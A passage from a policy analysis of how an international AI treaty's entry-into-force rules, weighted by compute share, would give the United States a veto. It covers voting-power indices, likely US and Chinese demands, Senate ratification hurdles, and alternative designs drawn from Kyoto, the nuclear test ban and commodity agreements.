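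A formal veto is also much easier to use than pressure on other states. According to *Distributional Conflict Between Powerful States and International Treaty Ratification*, powerful states that favour the status quo can be expected to discourage others from ratifying. That can take a lot of effort, as the American campaign against the shipping rules did in 2025. Under a compute threshold of 67 percent, the United States could block a treaty just by not ratifying it.

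Some treaties need a weighted condition for a practical reason. The draft statute described in *Thresholds for entry into force of the Statute of the Advisory Centre*, by UNCITRAL (the UN's trade law commission), requires both a minimum number of members and a minimum total of their contributions, presumably because the centre could not operate without enough money. A compute threshold has a similar justification only if the treaty cannot work without covering that much compute, which depends on what the treaty regulates.

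The case for a veto is strongest for a treaty that restricts the training of very powerful models. If the United States stayed out, American companies could continue with most of the world's compute, and the states that complied would give up some of their own development for little added safety. In climate models, a partial agreement still lowers total emissions, even though outsiders respond by cutting less. With AI, a single developer outside the treaty could build the system that the members wanted to prevent. A treaty covering 28 percent of compute might then have almost no value, in which case the willing states would lose very little by giving the United States a formal veto.

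China matters for the same reason. MIRI estimates that China is six months behind, so a treaty without it would not hold for long. A 67 percent threshold would ensure that other states are not bound before the United States joins, but the United States could still be bound without China. A training treaty could let willing states begin preparations while they wait, as the test ban treaty did with its monitoring network.

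**Shared standards.** Common methods for testing and documenting AI systems are worth having even if far fewer states adopt them. A developer that tests a model once for all members saves money however much compute those members own, and governments can apply the standard to American products sold in their markets. The benefit depends more on the size of the combined market than on the members' share of compute. Suppose that standards would bring 100 units of joint gain, and that the willing states could get 60 of them without the United States. An equal split of the remaining 40 would give the United States 20, while a formal veto would let it claim 50, half of the total. Two competing sets of standards would raise costs for everyone, which is a reason to invite the United States but not to delay the standards until it joins.

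Incident reporting, in which members share reports of AI accidents and misuse, has the least need for a high threshold. Each report is useful to other members and takes little work to write. If a government gains more from investigating and reporting incidents than it spends on the work, b is greater than c, and there is no free-rider problem for a threshold to solve.

An American absence would still leave a serious gap, because many of the most important incidents may happen inside American laboratories before a model is released. The other members could require reports only about systems that companies operate or sell in their territory. But they could start with those reports and share them only with one another. This would give the United States a reason to join later, but no power to stop the others from starting.

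## What could the United States or China demand in return for ratifying an AI treaty?

Neither the United States nor China has said what it would want in return for ratifying a binding AI treaty. The Trump administration opposes global AI rules, while China supports international cooperation but has not proposed binding limits on its own most advanced models. Any list of their demands is therefore an inference from announced policies and earlier treaties. The United States might ask for a lasting veto over how the treaty works, an exemption for military AI and limits on inspection. China might ask for the same things, as well as better chips. Either could also accept trade concessions, as Russia did when it ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2004, but the United States would be giving up far more than Russia did.

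### The American and Chinese positions

The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for countering Chinese influence in the international bodies that write AI rules. That September, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The next day, the UN launched a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Axios (2025) warned that the United States might stay out of any global agreement on AI disasters. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that Kratsios repeated the rejection at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

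President Donald Trump took the same line on 19 November 2026 at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, but news agencies disagree about one word. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes him as opposing any form of "globalist regulation", which is a rejection of international rules. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) has "robust regulation" in the same sentence, which would extend his objection to strong rules of any kind. He also said AI has "some bad elements" that need careful management.

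Kratsios has criticized international agencies more than treaties themselves. A treaty that the United States and China enforced through their own inspectors would be easier to reconcile with his position than one with a powerful central body. However, no American official has offered such a treaty, and Trump's remarks leave little room for one if "robust" is the right word.

China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after the American plan. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the same conference, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters, and President Xi Jinping promoted the idea at the APEC summit in South Korea in November. The action plan treats the UN as the main forum for AI governance. It calls for common standards, risk testing, shared information about safety threats and help for developing countries.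 It sets no ceiling on compute or training runs and creates no inspectorate. Supporting the plan commits China to very little, so China's support is weak evidence that it would accept a treaty restricting Chinese developers.

### What the two governments have agreed so far

Despite his objection to global governance, Trump has negotiated with China. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, the two sides discussed a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that keeping the American lead was "of utmost importance" and that China wanted to discuss guardrails because of that lead (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

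In September, at a summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Bessent later said that the two governments expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but that their interests "will not always coincide" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

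After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all major military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for cooperation on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention an agreement on military decisions. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

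None of these arrangements needs ratification or limits what either country may build. But they suggest that the easiest subjects for a first treaty are incident reporting and testing methods, which have little need for a high compute threshold.

### Thirty-four senators

Under the US Constitution, a president can ratify a treaty only if two thirds of the senators voting approve it. If all 100 vote, 34 can block it. The 17 least populous states, which had about 7 percent of the American population in the 2020 census, elect 34 senators. At a compute threshold of 50, 67 or 80 percent, those senators could prevent the treaty from taking effect anywhere in the world.

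In July 2012, the number of Republican senators who had declared their opposition to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea reached 34, enough to block it, and its supporters gave up on a vote. That December the Senate voted 61 to 38 for a UN convention on the rights of people with disabilities, five votes too few, although much of it was modeled on American law. Neither party has held 67 seats since the 1960s, so a treaty still needs votes from both parties, even after the Republican losses in the November 2026 midterm elections.

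A single senator can also delay a treaty by controlling the schedule. In 1998 Jesse Helms, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, refused to consider the nuclear test ban treaty until President Bill Clinton submitted the Kyoto Protocol and an agreement on missile defence, both of which Helms hoped to defeat. He was making a demand of his own government, and other countries could not have satisfied it.

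Senators can also attach conditions to their approval. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions. In approving an AI treaty, the Senate could likewise add demands that American negotiators had never made.

Other governments may offer better terms to a president who can plausibly claim that the Senate will refuse anything less. The economist Thomas Schelling argued more generally that negotiators can be harder to push when they have limited freedom to concede. But the same constraint makes an American promise less valuable, because a president who has received concessions still cannot guarantee 67 votes. Foreign governments may hesitate to make concessions for a ratification that might never come.

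### What an executive agreement would change

American presidents conclude most international agreements without a two-thirds vote in the Senate. They can act on their own authority or ask both houses of Congress to approve the agreement by law. These executive agreements bind the United States under international law as treaties do, and would count toward a compute threshold if the AI treaty's text let states join by "acceptance" or "approval" as well as ratification.

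| Route | Approval in Congress | Who in Congress can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | two thirds of senators voting | 34 senators |
| Agreement approved by ordinary law | majorities in both houses, and by tradition 60 senators to end debate | 41 senators, or a majority of the House |
| Agreement under a special fast-track law | majorities in both houses | a majority of either house |
| President's own authority | none | nobody directly |

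Approving the treaty by ordinary law would raise the number of senators needed to block it from 34 to only 41, and would let the House of Representatives block it too. Congress approved the International Monetary Fund's 2010 reform this way, after holding it up for five years. A fast-track law would make approval easier still, but Congress would have to pass that law first.

President Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement on his own authority. A president could probably join an agreement to report incidents or share testing methods the same way, because agencies can do much of the work under their existing powers. Joining a treaty that limited training runs would be harder. A president acting alone cannot override existing law, and new duties for AI companies or access for foreign inspectors would probably require legislation. Congress could then block the treaty in practice by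 refusing to pass that legislation.

A later president could withdraw from an executive agreement, as Trump did with the Paris Agreement. Senate approval offers only limited protection against this, since presidents have also left treaties that the Senate approved. George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Trump left a treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles in 2019. For now, Trump's own view matters more than whether the agreement goes to the Senate, because an executive agreement would avoid the Senate's veto but would still need his approval.

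### Demands that fit stated policy

The demands below are inferences. The last column gives a policy, proposal or precedent that makes each one plausible.

| Possible demand | Likely to come from | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent council seat with a veto | both | MIRI's draft treaty |
| Exemption for military AI | both | the Council of Europe's AI convention leaves out national defence |
| Limits on inspection | both | American law on chemical weapons inspections; China's position in the test ban talks |
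| Freedom to keep chip export controls | United States | US Commerce Department rule of November 2026 |
| Looser chip export controls | China | China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 |
| A role for the UN or a Shanghai headquarters | China | China's action plan and proposed organization |

Either country could demand **a permanent seat** with a veto in a council like the one in MIRI's draft, which would outlast its veto over the treaty's entry into force. For the United States, this would answer Kratsios's objection to centralized control, because the council could not act against American wishes. China already has a permanent veto in the UN Security Council, but a council run by two states would fit awkwardly with its AI policy, which emphasizes a stronger voice for developing countries.

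The International Atomic Energy Agency's Board of Governors reserves seats for the members most advanced in nuclear technology, which in practice gives the largest nuclear states a permanent place but no veto. Other governments could offer the United States and China the same in an AI treaty. Washington would probably not accept a seat without a veto, given its hostility to international control.

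The United States or China could demand a military exemption. The United States won one in the Kyoto talks, where governments agreed not to count emissions from multilateral military operations under the UN Charter. Clinton's government signed the protocol but never submitted it to the Senate. The exemption stayed in the rules even though the United States never ratified, so a state can gain from a concession in the text without ratifying in return.

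China might want similar freedom. In UN talks in 2018 it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. The Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent described it, concerns who makes the final decision in a military operation, and it also leaves both countries free to develop the systems. A military exemption would do much more damage to an AI treaty than to the Kyoto Protocol, because military and civilian developers can use the same chips. A government could train a forbidden model in a data centre it had declared military.

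The United States or China could demand limits on inspection. The American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, although the convention gives members no such right. The law also forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country for analysis. An equivalent demand for an AI treaty might be that inspectors never copy a model or see its training data. Some such limits would be reasonable, because a stolen model is worth a great deal and inspectors can count a site's chips without reading what runs on them. But a right to refuse inspections altogether would make the treaty very hard to enforce.

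China also bargained over inspections in the test ban negotiations. It pushed to make on-site inspections harder to approve, and the final text requires the votes of 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members instead of a simple majority. Inspection rules in an AI treaty could matter more to China than to the United States, since outsiders know much less about how much compute China has and where it is.

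Looser American controls on chip exports are the most obvious thing for China to request, because its 2023 initiative opposes unilateral measures that disrupt the AI supply chain. Bessent said that the most advanced chip Chinese companies can buy with a licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200, and that they had ordered few of them because China was building its own chips. More H200s would therefore be a small reward. China would gain more from newer chips, or from an end to the November 2026 rule against renting American chips abroad, which covers data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

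Paying China in chips would strengthen its position under the threshold. If the treaty used current compute shares and other countries' stocks stayed the same, China would pass 20 percent by adding chips equal to about 12.5 percent of today's world total, which would give it a formal veto at an 80 percent threshold. Fixing the weights beforehand, as Kyoto did, would avoid this, but China would still have more compute for developing AI if it later withdrew.

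The American government might demand the opposite, a clause that lets it keep all its export controls. Trump could loosen many controls without the Senate, but members of Congress who distrust China are pushing for stricter ones, as Business Standard reports. If 34 senators made tight controls a condition of their approval, the concession most likely to win over Beijing would prevent the United States from ratifying the treaty.

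### Why Russia was easier to pay

Easier trade terms were enough to get Russia to ratify the Kyoto Protocol because it had to give up almost nothing. An AI treaty would require the United States to restrict its leading industry. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the largest American technology companies' spending on computing clusters at $670 billion in 2026, about 2 percent of the country's economic output.

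They also estimate that a year's delay costs a typical 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of its lifetime value. At that rate, a treaty that delayed 10 gigawatts of new data centres by a year would cost their owners around $55 billion. This estimate applies to a treaty that stops construction. A treaty that restricted only the training of the most powerful models would cost less, because the data centres could still run existing models for paying customers.

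Trade concessions could cover only a small part of such a loss. The United States and China have negotiated tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports in each direction. Even if China removed a 20 percent tariff from all $30 billion of American goods, that would save $6 billion a year, less than 1 percent of what the American companies are spending. The two governments discuss AI and trade at the same summits, and Bessent works on both, so a package like the one in 2004 is possible. China could also offer steadier supplies of rare earths, which it restricted in 2025 in response to American tariffs. These offers could make up for the modest cost of an incident-reporting treaty, but hardly for the losses from a halt to frontier development.

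| | Russia and Kyoto, 2004 | United States and an AI treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the veto | the American refusal | its own 72 percent share, at 50, 67 and 80 percent |
| Cost of complying | almost none | potentially tens of billions of dollars, and part of its lead |
| Payment from another field | easier entry to the World Trade Organization | possible, but small compared with the cost |
| Legislature | the Duma approved by 334 votes to 73 once Putin had decided | 34 senators can refuse the president |
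| Effect of refusing for good | Russia loses the chance to sell emission rights | American companies stay free to expand |

The difference in the last row makes a permanent American refusal more credible than a Russian one was. Other governments cannot assume that any offer would persuade the United States to ratify. If it values its lead more than everything they can offer, a treaty that needs its ratification will not enter into force.

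Chinese restraint on AI may be the most valuable thing anyone could offer the United States. Only China can provide it, and it would be part of the treaty itself rather than a concession on another issue.

### Why Washington needs China more than the threshold does

China has no veto at a threshold of 80 percent, because the United States and two blocs could bring the treaty into force without it. But it seems politically very unlikely that the United States would restrict its own companies while Chinese companies remained unrestricted. Trump has repeatedly objected to international rules because they might hold his country back against China, and Bessent has called for more openness "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*).

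The Senate took the same view in 1997, when it voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty without commitments for developing countries such as China. China's emissions were then well below those of the United States. Its AI developers are close competitors of American ones, which gives senators a stronger reason to insist on Chinese participation.

In the five-player example, twelve coalitions can bring the treaty into force at 80 percent, and China belongs to eight of them. If the United States refuses to ratify without China, the four coalitions without China can no longer form. China is then necessary to every remaining coalition, and its power to prevent action rises from 0.33 to 1. The three blocs lose all their power, because the United States and China together have 82 percent and can bring the treaty into force by themselves.

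If the United States insisted on China's participation, it would also raise China's expected share of any gain and give up part of its own bargaining power. China's score on the Shapley–Shubik index would rise from 15 to 50 percent, while the American score would fall from 65 to 50. The same thing happens at a threshold of 67 percent, where China's formal score is zero. American negotiators would therefore gain from appearing willing to go ahead with other partners, but their government's emphasis on the race with China makes that willingness hard to believe.

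An American coalition without China is more plausible for other purposes. Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose that democracies cooperate on safety research, incident reporting and supply chains to stay ahead of authoritarian states. None of that requires China to ratify, so China could demand little in return for doing so. China's leverage is greatest if the treaty limits how quickly the leading developers may advance.

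Even then, China may not be able to hold out as long as the United States. If Bessent is right that Beijing wants guardrails because it is behind, China would benefit from a limit that slowed the leader, so a Chinese threat never to ratify would be less believable than an American one. But if Chinese leaders expect their own chip industry to close the gap, they might prefer to wait and negotiate later with a larger share of the world's compute.

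## Which changes to the rule remove the veto, and what do they cost?

A change removes the American veto only if it lets the other states bring the treaty into force without the United States. A cap on each state's weight can do this, as can a threshold of 28 percent or less, a count that leaves out American compute, or a clause that lets ratifiers waive the compute condition. Requiring a minimum number of ratifiers, or naming the states that must join, leaves the veto in place. The unavoidable drawback of removing the veto is that the treaty could start with 28 percent or less of the world's AI compute, because the other states together hold only 28 percent.

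Removing the veto also weakens the American reason to join. In the earlier example of costs and benefits, the United States gains 10 units from a treaty that covers everyone, but 28 if the other four comply without it. The second outcome becomes possible only when the veto is removed.

The table applies eight rules to the five-player example. The last column shows the smallest share of world compute with which the treaty could take effect.

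| Rule | Shapley–Shubik: US / China / each bloc (percent) | US power to prevent | Can block alone | Can block if the US refuses | Least compute covered (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67 percent and three ratifiers | 60 / 10 / 10 | 1 | US | treaty already fails | 84 |
| Weights capped at 25, half of the capped total | 60 / 10 / 10 | 0.875 | nobody | China and every bloc | 28 |
| 20 percent | 65 / 15 / 6.7 | 0.6 | nobody | China | 22 |
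| 20 percent and three ratifiers | 25 / 25 / 16.7 | 0.47 | nobody | China | 22 |
| 67 percent of compute outside the US | 0 / 50 / 16.7 | 0 | China | China | 22 |
| 60 percent of compute outside the US | 0 / 25 / 25 | 0 | nobody | nobody | 18 |
| US, China and any third ratifier | 45 / 45 / 3.3 | 1 | US, China | treaty already fails | 88 |
| 67 percent or, after a delay, any three ratifiers | 60 / 10 / 10 | 0.52 | nobody | nobody | 18 |

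### A minimum of three ratifiers

With a 67 percent threshold and a count condition of three, eleven coalitions can bring the treaty into force. Each consists of the United States and at least two others. The United States is critical to all eleven, so its power to prevent action stays at 1. China and each bloc are critical only to the three coalitions in which they and exactly one other player join the United States, so each has a power to prevent action of 0.27, compared with zero without the count condition.

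The United States' score on the Shapley–Shubik index drops from 100 to 60 percent because it is pivotal only when it joins third, fourth or fifth. The other four score 10 percent each. China's larger share of compute gives it no advantage over a bloc, because American compute alone meets the threshold and only the number of partners matters.

The count condition stops the United States from bringing the treaty into force alone. It also gives the other four some power over one another, because if two of them refuse, each of the remaining two has a conditional veto. But the four still cannot bring the treaty into force without the United States.

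Even this modest effect depends on treating each bloc as one ratifier. With almost 200 states to choose from, the United States could easily find two partners without data centres. A drafter could count only states with at least 1 percent of the world's compute, but then states near that line would have a reason to dispute the measurements. The treaty would also have to specify whether groups such as the European Union (EU) ratify as one party. In Le Tensorer and Merlin's simulated climate treaty, which has a 65 percent threshold, Germany alone has a power to prevent of 0.18, while the EU as a single party has 0.81.

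### A cap on each state's weight

Suppose instead that no state can count for more than 25 points. The American weight falls from 72 to 25, the others keep theirs, and the total falls from 100 to 53. If the treaty requires half of that total, or 26.5 points, the United States needs one partner. The other four hold 28 points and can bring the treaty into force without it, so the United States loses its veto.

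Sixteen coalitions now win. Fifteen contain the United States and at least one partner, and one consists of the other four. The United States is critical to fourteen of the sixteen, so its power to prevent is 0.875. It is not critical to the coalition of the other four or to the coalition of all five, which would still win without it.

Yet the Shapley–Shubik scores are the same as under the count condition, 60 percent for the United States and 10 percent for each of the others. Under both rules the United States is pivotal in three of the five joining positions, which are second, third and fourth with the cap and third, fourth and fifth with the count condition. A state has a veto exactly when it would be pivotal if it joined last. The index averages over all five positions, so the scores don't show that the United States has a veto only under the count condition.

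The normalised Banzhaf index is even more misleading. It gives the United States 48 percent under the count condition, where the country has a veto, and 64 percent under the cap, where it has none. A drafter who relied on this index to limit American blocking power would choose the count condition and leave the veto in place. Coleman's power to prevent is the right measure because it equals 1 only for a state with a veto.

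Under the cap, the other four have 28 points and need 26.5, so if the United States refuses to ratify the treaty, all four must ratify for it to take effect. This gives China and each bloc a conditional veto, and a bloc with 6 percent of the world's compute could bargain as Russia did in 2004. Lowering the requirement to 40 percent of the capped total, or 21.2 points, would leave only China with a conditional veto. But the United States has 25 points, so it could then bring the treaty into force alone.

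Higher thresholds need tighter caps. If the other states hold 28 points and the American weight is capped at c, the veto disappears when

28 ≥ q(28 + c).

At a threshold of one half, any cap up to 28 points is low enough to remove the veto. At 67 percent, the cap must be below 14. At 80 percent, it must come down to 6, which also reduces China's weight. All five players then count equally, regardless of their compute.

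A cap written as a fixed number of points could also stop working. If the American share rose to 76 percent, as it could within a year at the recent pace, the other states would have 24 points against the United States' capped 25, and the veto would return. Drafters could prevent this by fixing the shares at a reference date, as Kyoto did, or by limiting each state's weight to the combined weight of all the others.

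The blocs could gain a good deal by ratifying together under the cap. If the three merged into one player with 18 points, any two of the United States, China and the merged bloc could start the treaty, and each would score a third on the Shapley–Shubik index. The American score would fall from 60 to 33 percent with no change in its weight. But if the United States refused to ratify, both China and the merged bloc would still be necessary.

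The International Coffee Organization's *International Coffee Agreement 2022* (2022) is a precedent for capping voting weight. Exporting countries share 1,000 votes and importing countries another 1,000, mostly in proportion to their trade, and no member may hold two thirds or more of the votes in its category. The agreement enters into force once governments with at least two thirds of the votes in each category have ratified it. The cap therefore stops one large importer from meeting the importers' threshold alone, but a country with more than a third of the importers' votes, such as 40 percent, could still block the agreement. To remove that veto, the cap would have to be no higher than one third.

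The United States would probably object to a rule that counted only about a third of its compute. It might not be able to keep that rule out of the text, because under Article 9 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a conference normally adopts a treaty by a vote of two thirds of the states present and voting. But negotiators who want the United States to ratify have a reason not to outvote it on the entry clause.

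### A threshold of 20 percent

At a threshold of 20 percent, the United States can start the treaty alone, and China can start it with any two blocs. Of the twenty winning coalitions, the United States is critical to twelve, China to four and each bloc to two. Each is critical to the same number of coalitions at 80 percent, and both indices give the same scores at the two thresholds, including 65 percent for the United States on Shapley–Shubik.

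The scores at 20 and 80 percent match because any group that can start the treaty at 20 percent could block it at 80. The state that is pivotal at one threshold is also pivotal at the other when the order of joining is reversed. But on Coleman's measures, lowering the threshold from 80 to 20 percent cuts the United States' power to prevent from 1 to 0.6 and raises its power to initiate from 0.6 to 1. China's power to prevent falls from 0.33 to 0.2.

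If the United States refuses to ratify, China holds the position that Russia held under Kyoto. The remaining states have 28 percent and need 20, so they can lose 8. They can therefore meet the threshold without any one bloc's 6 percent, but not without China's 10. China could then demand concessions from the blocs, whose only alternative would be to bring in the United States.

The low threshold also lets the United States bring the treaty into force before any other country ratifies it. The treaty would then bind only the United States, but entry into force can start deadlines and set up institutions. As the first party, the United States might strongly influence those institutions' procedures before other countries join.

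Adding a count condition of three solves this, but it also gives the United States and China equal power, although the United States has seven times as much compute. Any three players can now start the treaty unless they are the three blocs, which together have only 18 percent of the compute. The United States and China each have 25 percent on the Shapley–Shubik index and a power to prevent of 0.47. If either refuses to ratify, the treaty cannot start without the other.

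This combination gives no state a veto at the outset and prevents a one-member treaty. But China and two blocs could bring the treaty into force with 22 percent of the world's compute. That share might be enough for shared reporting of AI incidents, but far too little for a limit on training powerful models. American negotiators would also have little reason to accept a rule that put their country level with China.

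### Leaving American compute out of the count

A treaty could count only the compute held outside the United States. China's 10 points out of 28 would then count as 35.7 percent, and each bloc's 6 points as 21.4 percent. The United States could still join, but its decision would not affect when the treaty took effect.

At 67 percent of this smaller total, China has a veto, because the three blocs together have only 64.3 percent. At 60 percent, any three of the four can bring the treaty into force, so China loses its veto and has the same power as each bloc. An American refusal gives nobody a conditional veto, but if one of the four also refuses, each of the remaining three becomes necessary.

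| Estimate | China's share of compute outside the US (percent) | China has a veto above (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, customs records | 36 | 64 |
| Haag, known installations | 54 | 46 |
| Federal Reserve, later figures | 58 | 42 |

This rule is much more sensitive than the others to errors in the data. Estimates of China's share range from 10 to 18 percent of world compute, but from 36 to 58 percent of compute outside the United States. A drafter who trusted the customs data and set the threshold at 60 percent might give China a veto by mistake. To avoid this under all three estimates, the drafter would have to set the threshold no higher than about 42 percent.

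Excluding one country by name would also look hostile. The rule could instead exclude whichever state has the most compute, which is neutral wording with the same result today. Either version would no longer guarantee that the largest developer takes part. With a 60 percent threshold, the treaty could take effect with only the three blocs, which have 18 percent of the world's compute.

### Naming the required states

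Drafters could drop the compute threshold and list the states that must ratify. If the treaty needs the United States, China and any third ratifier, seven coalitions can bring it into force. The United States and China are critical to all seven, and each other bloc is critical to one. Both countries would therefore have a veto, whereas under a threshold of 67 percent of world compute only the United States would.

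A list has practical advantages. Nobody has to count chips or decide whether to assign them to the owner's country or the country where they are located. Neither leading state would have to comply before the other had joined. Everyone who votes on the text can also see who holds a veto, whereas a two-thirds threshold sounds neutral but gives the United States one.

A list of named states can't adjust when circumstances change. If a country outside the list became a leading developer, the treaty could enter into force without it, while a named state that had fallen far behind could still block the treaty. Fixed compute shares have the same problem, but a formula could at least use up-to-date figures.

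Naming a state in a treaty's entry clause can also provoke it, as the nuclear test ban treaty did with India. Johnson (2003) recalled in *Beyond Article XIV* that India had called the clause coercive. Johnson thought it had given pro-nuclear Indian politicians an excuse to stay out of the treaty.

A state on the list can also keep raising other demands. Egypt supports the test ban but has not ratified it. At the 2025 conference on the treaty, according to Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*, Egypt argued that entry into force could not be separated from universal membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and disarmament by the nuclear powers. Other governments cannot deliver either quickly, if at all. China or the United States could likewise tie an AI treaty to disputes over chips, trade or military forces.

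### A conference that can waive the condition

Another approach keeps a demanding threshold but lets the ratifiers set it aside. Johnson explains that the test ban's negotiators first discussed a waiver conference, which could have brought the treaty into force despite a missing ratification if there was enough support. They dropped the idea after some delegations opposed it early on. By the time many governments realised that the list of 44 states gave each state on it a veto, it was too late to bring the idea back.

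Canada, Austria and other middle powers did secure a weaker provision. Article XIV, as the Acronym Institute quotes it, provides for a conference if the treaty is not in force three years after the anniversary of its opening for signature and a majority of the ratifiers ask for one. The ratifiers can then "decide by consensus what measures consistent with international law" might speed up ratification, but the negotiating record makes clear that they cannot waive the list of required ratifiers.

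The conferences have therefore offered encouragement and practical help. In 2003 the participants agreed on twelve measures, including regional seminars and legal assistance for governments preparing to ratify, but could not agree to appoint a special representative. The treaty was still not in force when the fourteenth conference met in September 2025.

The 2003 meeting also showed why it matters who may vote. Under its rules, only states that had ratified could make decisions, while states that had only signed could give their views. Israel had signed but not ratified, yet the conference let it block a direct mention of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the final declaration. Johnson argued that this gave up one of the few incentives to ratify, since the right to block a consensus should be a reward for ratifying. If an AI treaty's waiver needed the consent of every signatory, a state that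 had signed but not ratified could block the waiver and keep its veto.

If signatories could vote on the waiver, weighting votes by compute would cause the same problem, because the United States would control the result. The ratifiers have to make the decision, counted by number rather than compute. Under the last rule in the table, the treaty normally needs 67 percent of compute, but after a delay any three ratifiers may agree to put it into force among themselves. The United States can still bring the treaty into force alone. If it refuses, any three of the other four can go ahead, so none of them gains a conditional veto unless another one also refuses.

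After the delay has passed, the American power to prevent under this rule is only 0.52. The United States again has a Shapley–Shubik score of 60 percent, because it is pivotal when it joins first, second or third. It has the same score under the count condition, where it holds a veto, and under the cap, where its ability to block is limited but much stronger than it is here. If the ordinary route also required three ratifiers, any three players could start the treaty after the delay, so all five would score 20 percent and compute would affect only how soon the treaty could start.

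A waiver can also work without a conference or a vote. The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean, set very demanding conditions for entry into force but let each ratifying state waive them for itself, and it took effect among the states that did. This avoided the main worry about a waiver by majority, which is that a state could be bound on weaker terms than it had accepted.

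Using an older treaty to get around a holdout helps only if the holdout has no veto under that treaty. One proposal was to amend the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty to make it a complete ban. Johnson pointed out that an amendment needs a majority of the parties that includes the United States, Russia and the United Kingdom, so it could not get around an American refusal.

### A threshold that falls with time

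The 2006 International Tropical Timber Agreement has an entry threshold that falls in stages, with separate conditions for countries that produce tropical timber and countries that import it.

| Stage | Producers required | Importers required | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 February 2008 | 12 governments with 60 percent of the producers' votes | 10 governments with 60 percent of imports | Full entry into force |
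| For six months from the same date | 10 governments with 50 percent | 7 governments with 50 percent | Provisional entry into force |
| From 1 September 2008 | Any that have ratified or agreed to apply it provisionally | The same | They meet and decide whether to start among themselves |

No producer had a veto at the first stage. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia had the most votes, but they held only 393 of 1,000 between them, so the other producers could have reached the required 600 without them. The lower threshold therefore helped with slow ratification by many countries rather than with a single holdout. The agreement still did not enter into force until December 2011, almost six years after its adoption.

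A similar reduction from 60 to 50 percent would not affect the American compute veto. A reduction from 80 to 67 percent would even help the United States, which would no longer need a partner. The final threshold would have to be 28 percent or less to remove the veto, and 18 percent or less to avoid a conditional veto for China.

If the United States opposed the treaty altogether, such a schedule would end its ability to block it. If it wanted a treaty but preferred others to bear the burden, the schedule would give it a reason to wait. In the example, it would wait for 28 units instead of taking 10 at once, unless the delay reduced the later benefit by almost two thirds. The others could weaken this incentive by withholding benefits such as shared test results from outsiders.

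States that ratified early might also regret ratifying when the threshold fell, because they could have to comply alongside far fewer partners than they had expected. The final stage of the timber agreement deals with this by letting each government decide again. Similarly, the coffee agreement let the governments that had ratified start it among themselves by mutual consent if it was not in force by 31 July 2024.

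They had not done so by October 2025. The International Coffee Organization's *Report on the 10th meeting of the Working Group* (2026) describes an impasse over who may sit on a new board for companies and civil society groups. The chair warned that some members might be waiting for the outcome before deciding whether to ratify. The EU, which votes as a single member, authorised its signature only on 24 February 2026, through the Council of the European Union's *Decisione (UE) 2026/1172 del Consiglio* (2026).

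The coffee countries could wait because they had extended the previous agreement until February 2028 (European Commission, *Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2025). An AI treaty would have no predecessor, so its supporters might sooner use a clause that lets willing states start without the others. But a few willing states may see little value in starting without the largest members.

### Provisional application

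Article 25 of the Vienna Convention also lets states apply all or part of a treaty before it enters into force, if the treaty provides for this or the states agree to it in some other way. States could therefore begin incident reporting under an AI treaty before its limits on training took effect.

The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on international law, explains in its *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021) that provisional application normally creates a binding duty to carry out the provisions concerned. A state that breaks them is legally responsible and cannot use its domestic law as an excuse. Provisional application binds only the states that agree to it, so the other four could proceed without imposing anything on the United States.

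Provisional application is also easy to leave. Unless the states have agreed otherwise, any of them can end its participation by notifying the others that it does not intend to join the treaty. The Commission chose not to recommend a standard notice period, though states can set their own. This weakness is tolerable for incident reports, but a limit on training would need a fixed notice period, because a member could otherwise benefit from its rivals' restraint and then leave at short notice.

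Governments can apply a treaty provisionally for a long time, and it can gain members without entering into force. The Commission mentions commodity agreements that never entered into force but that governments kept extending provisionally, such as the 1994 agreement on tropical timber. Guatemala, Mexico, Nigeria and Poland joined that agreement during the extensions.

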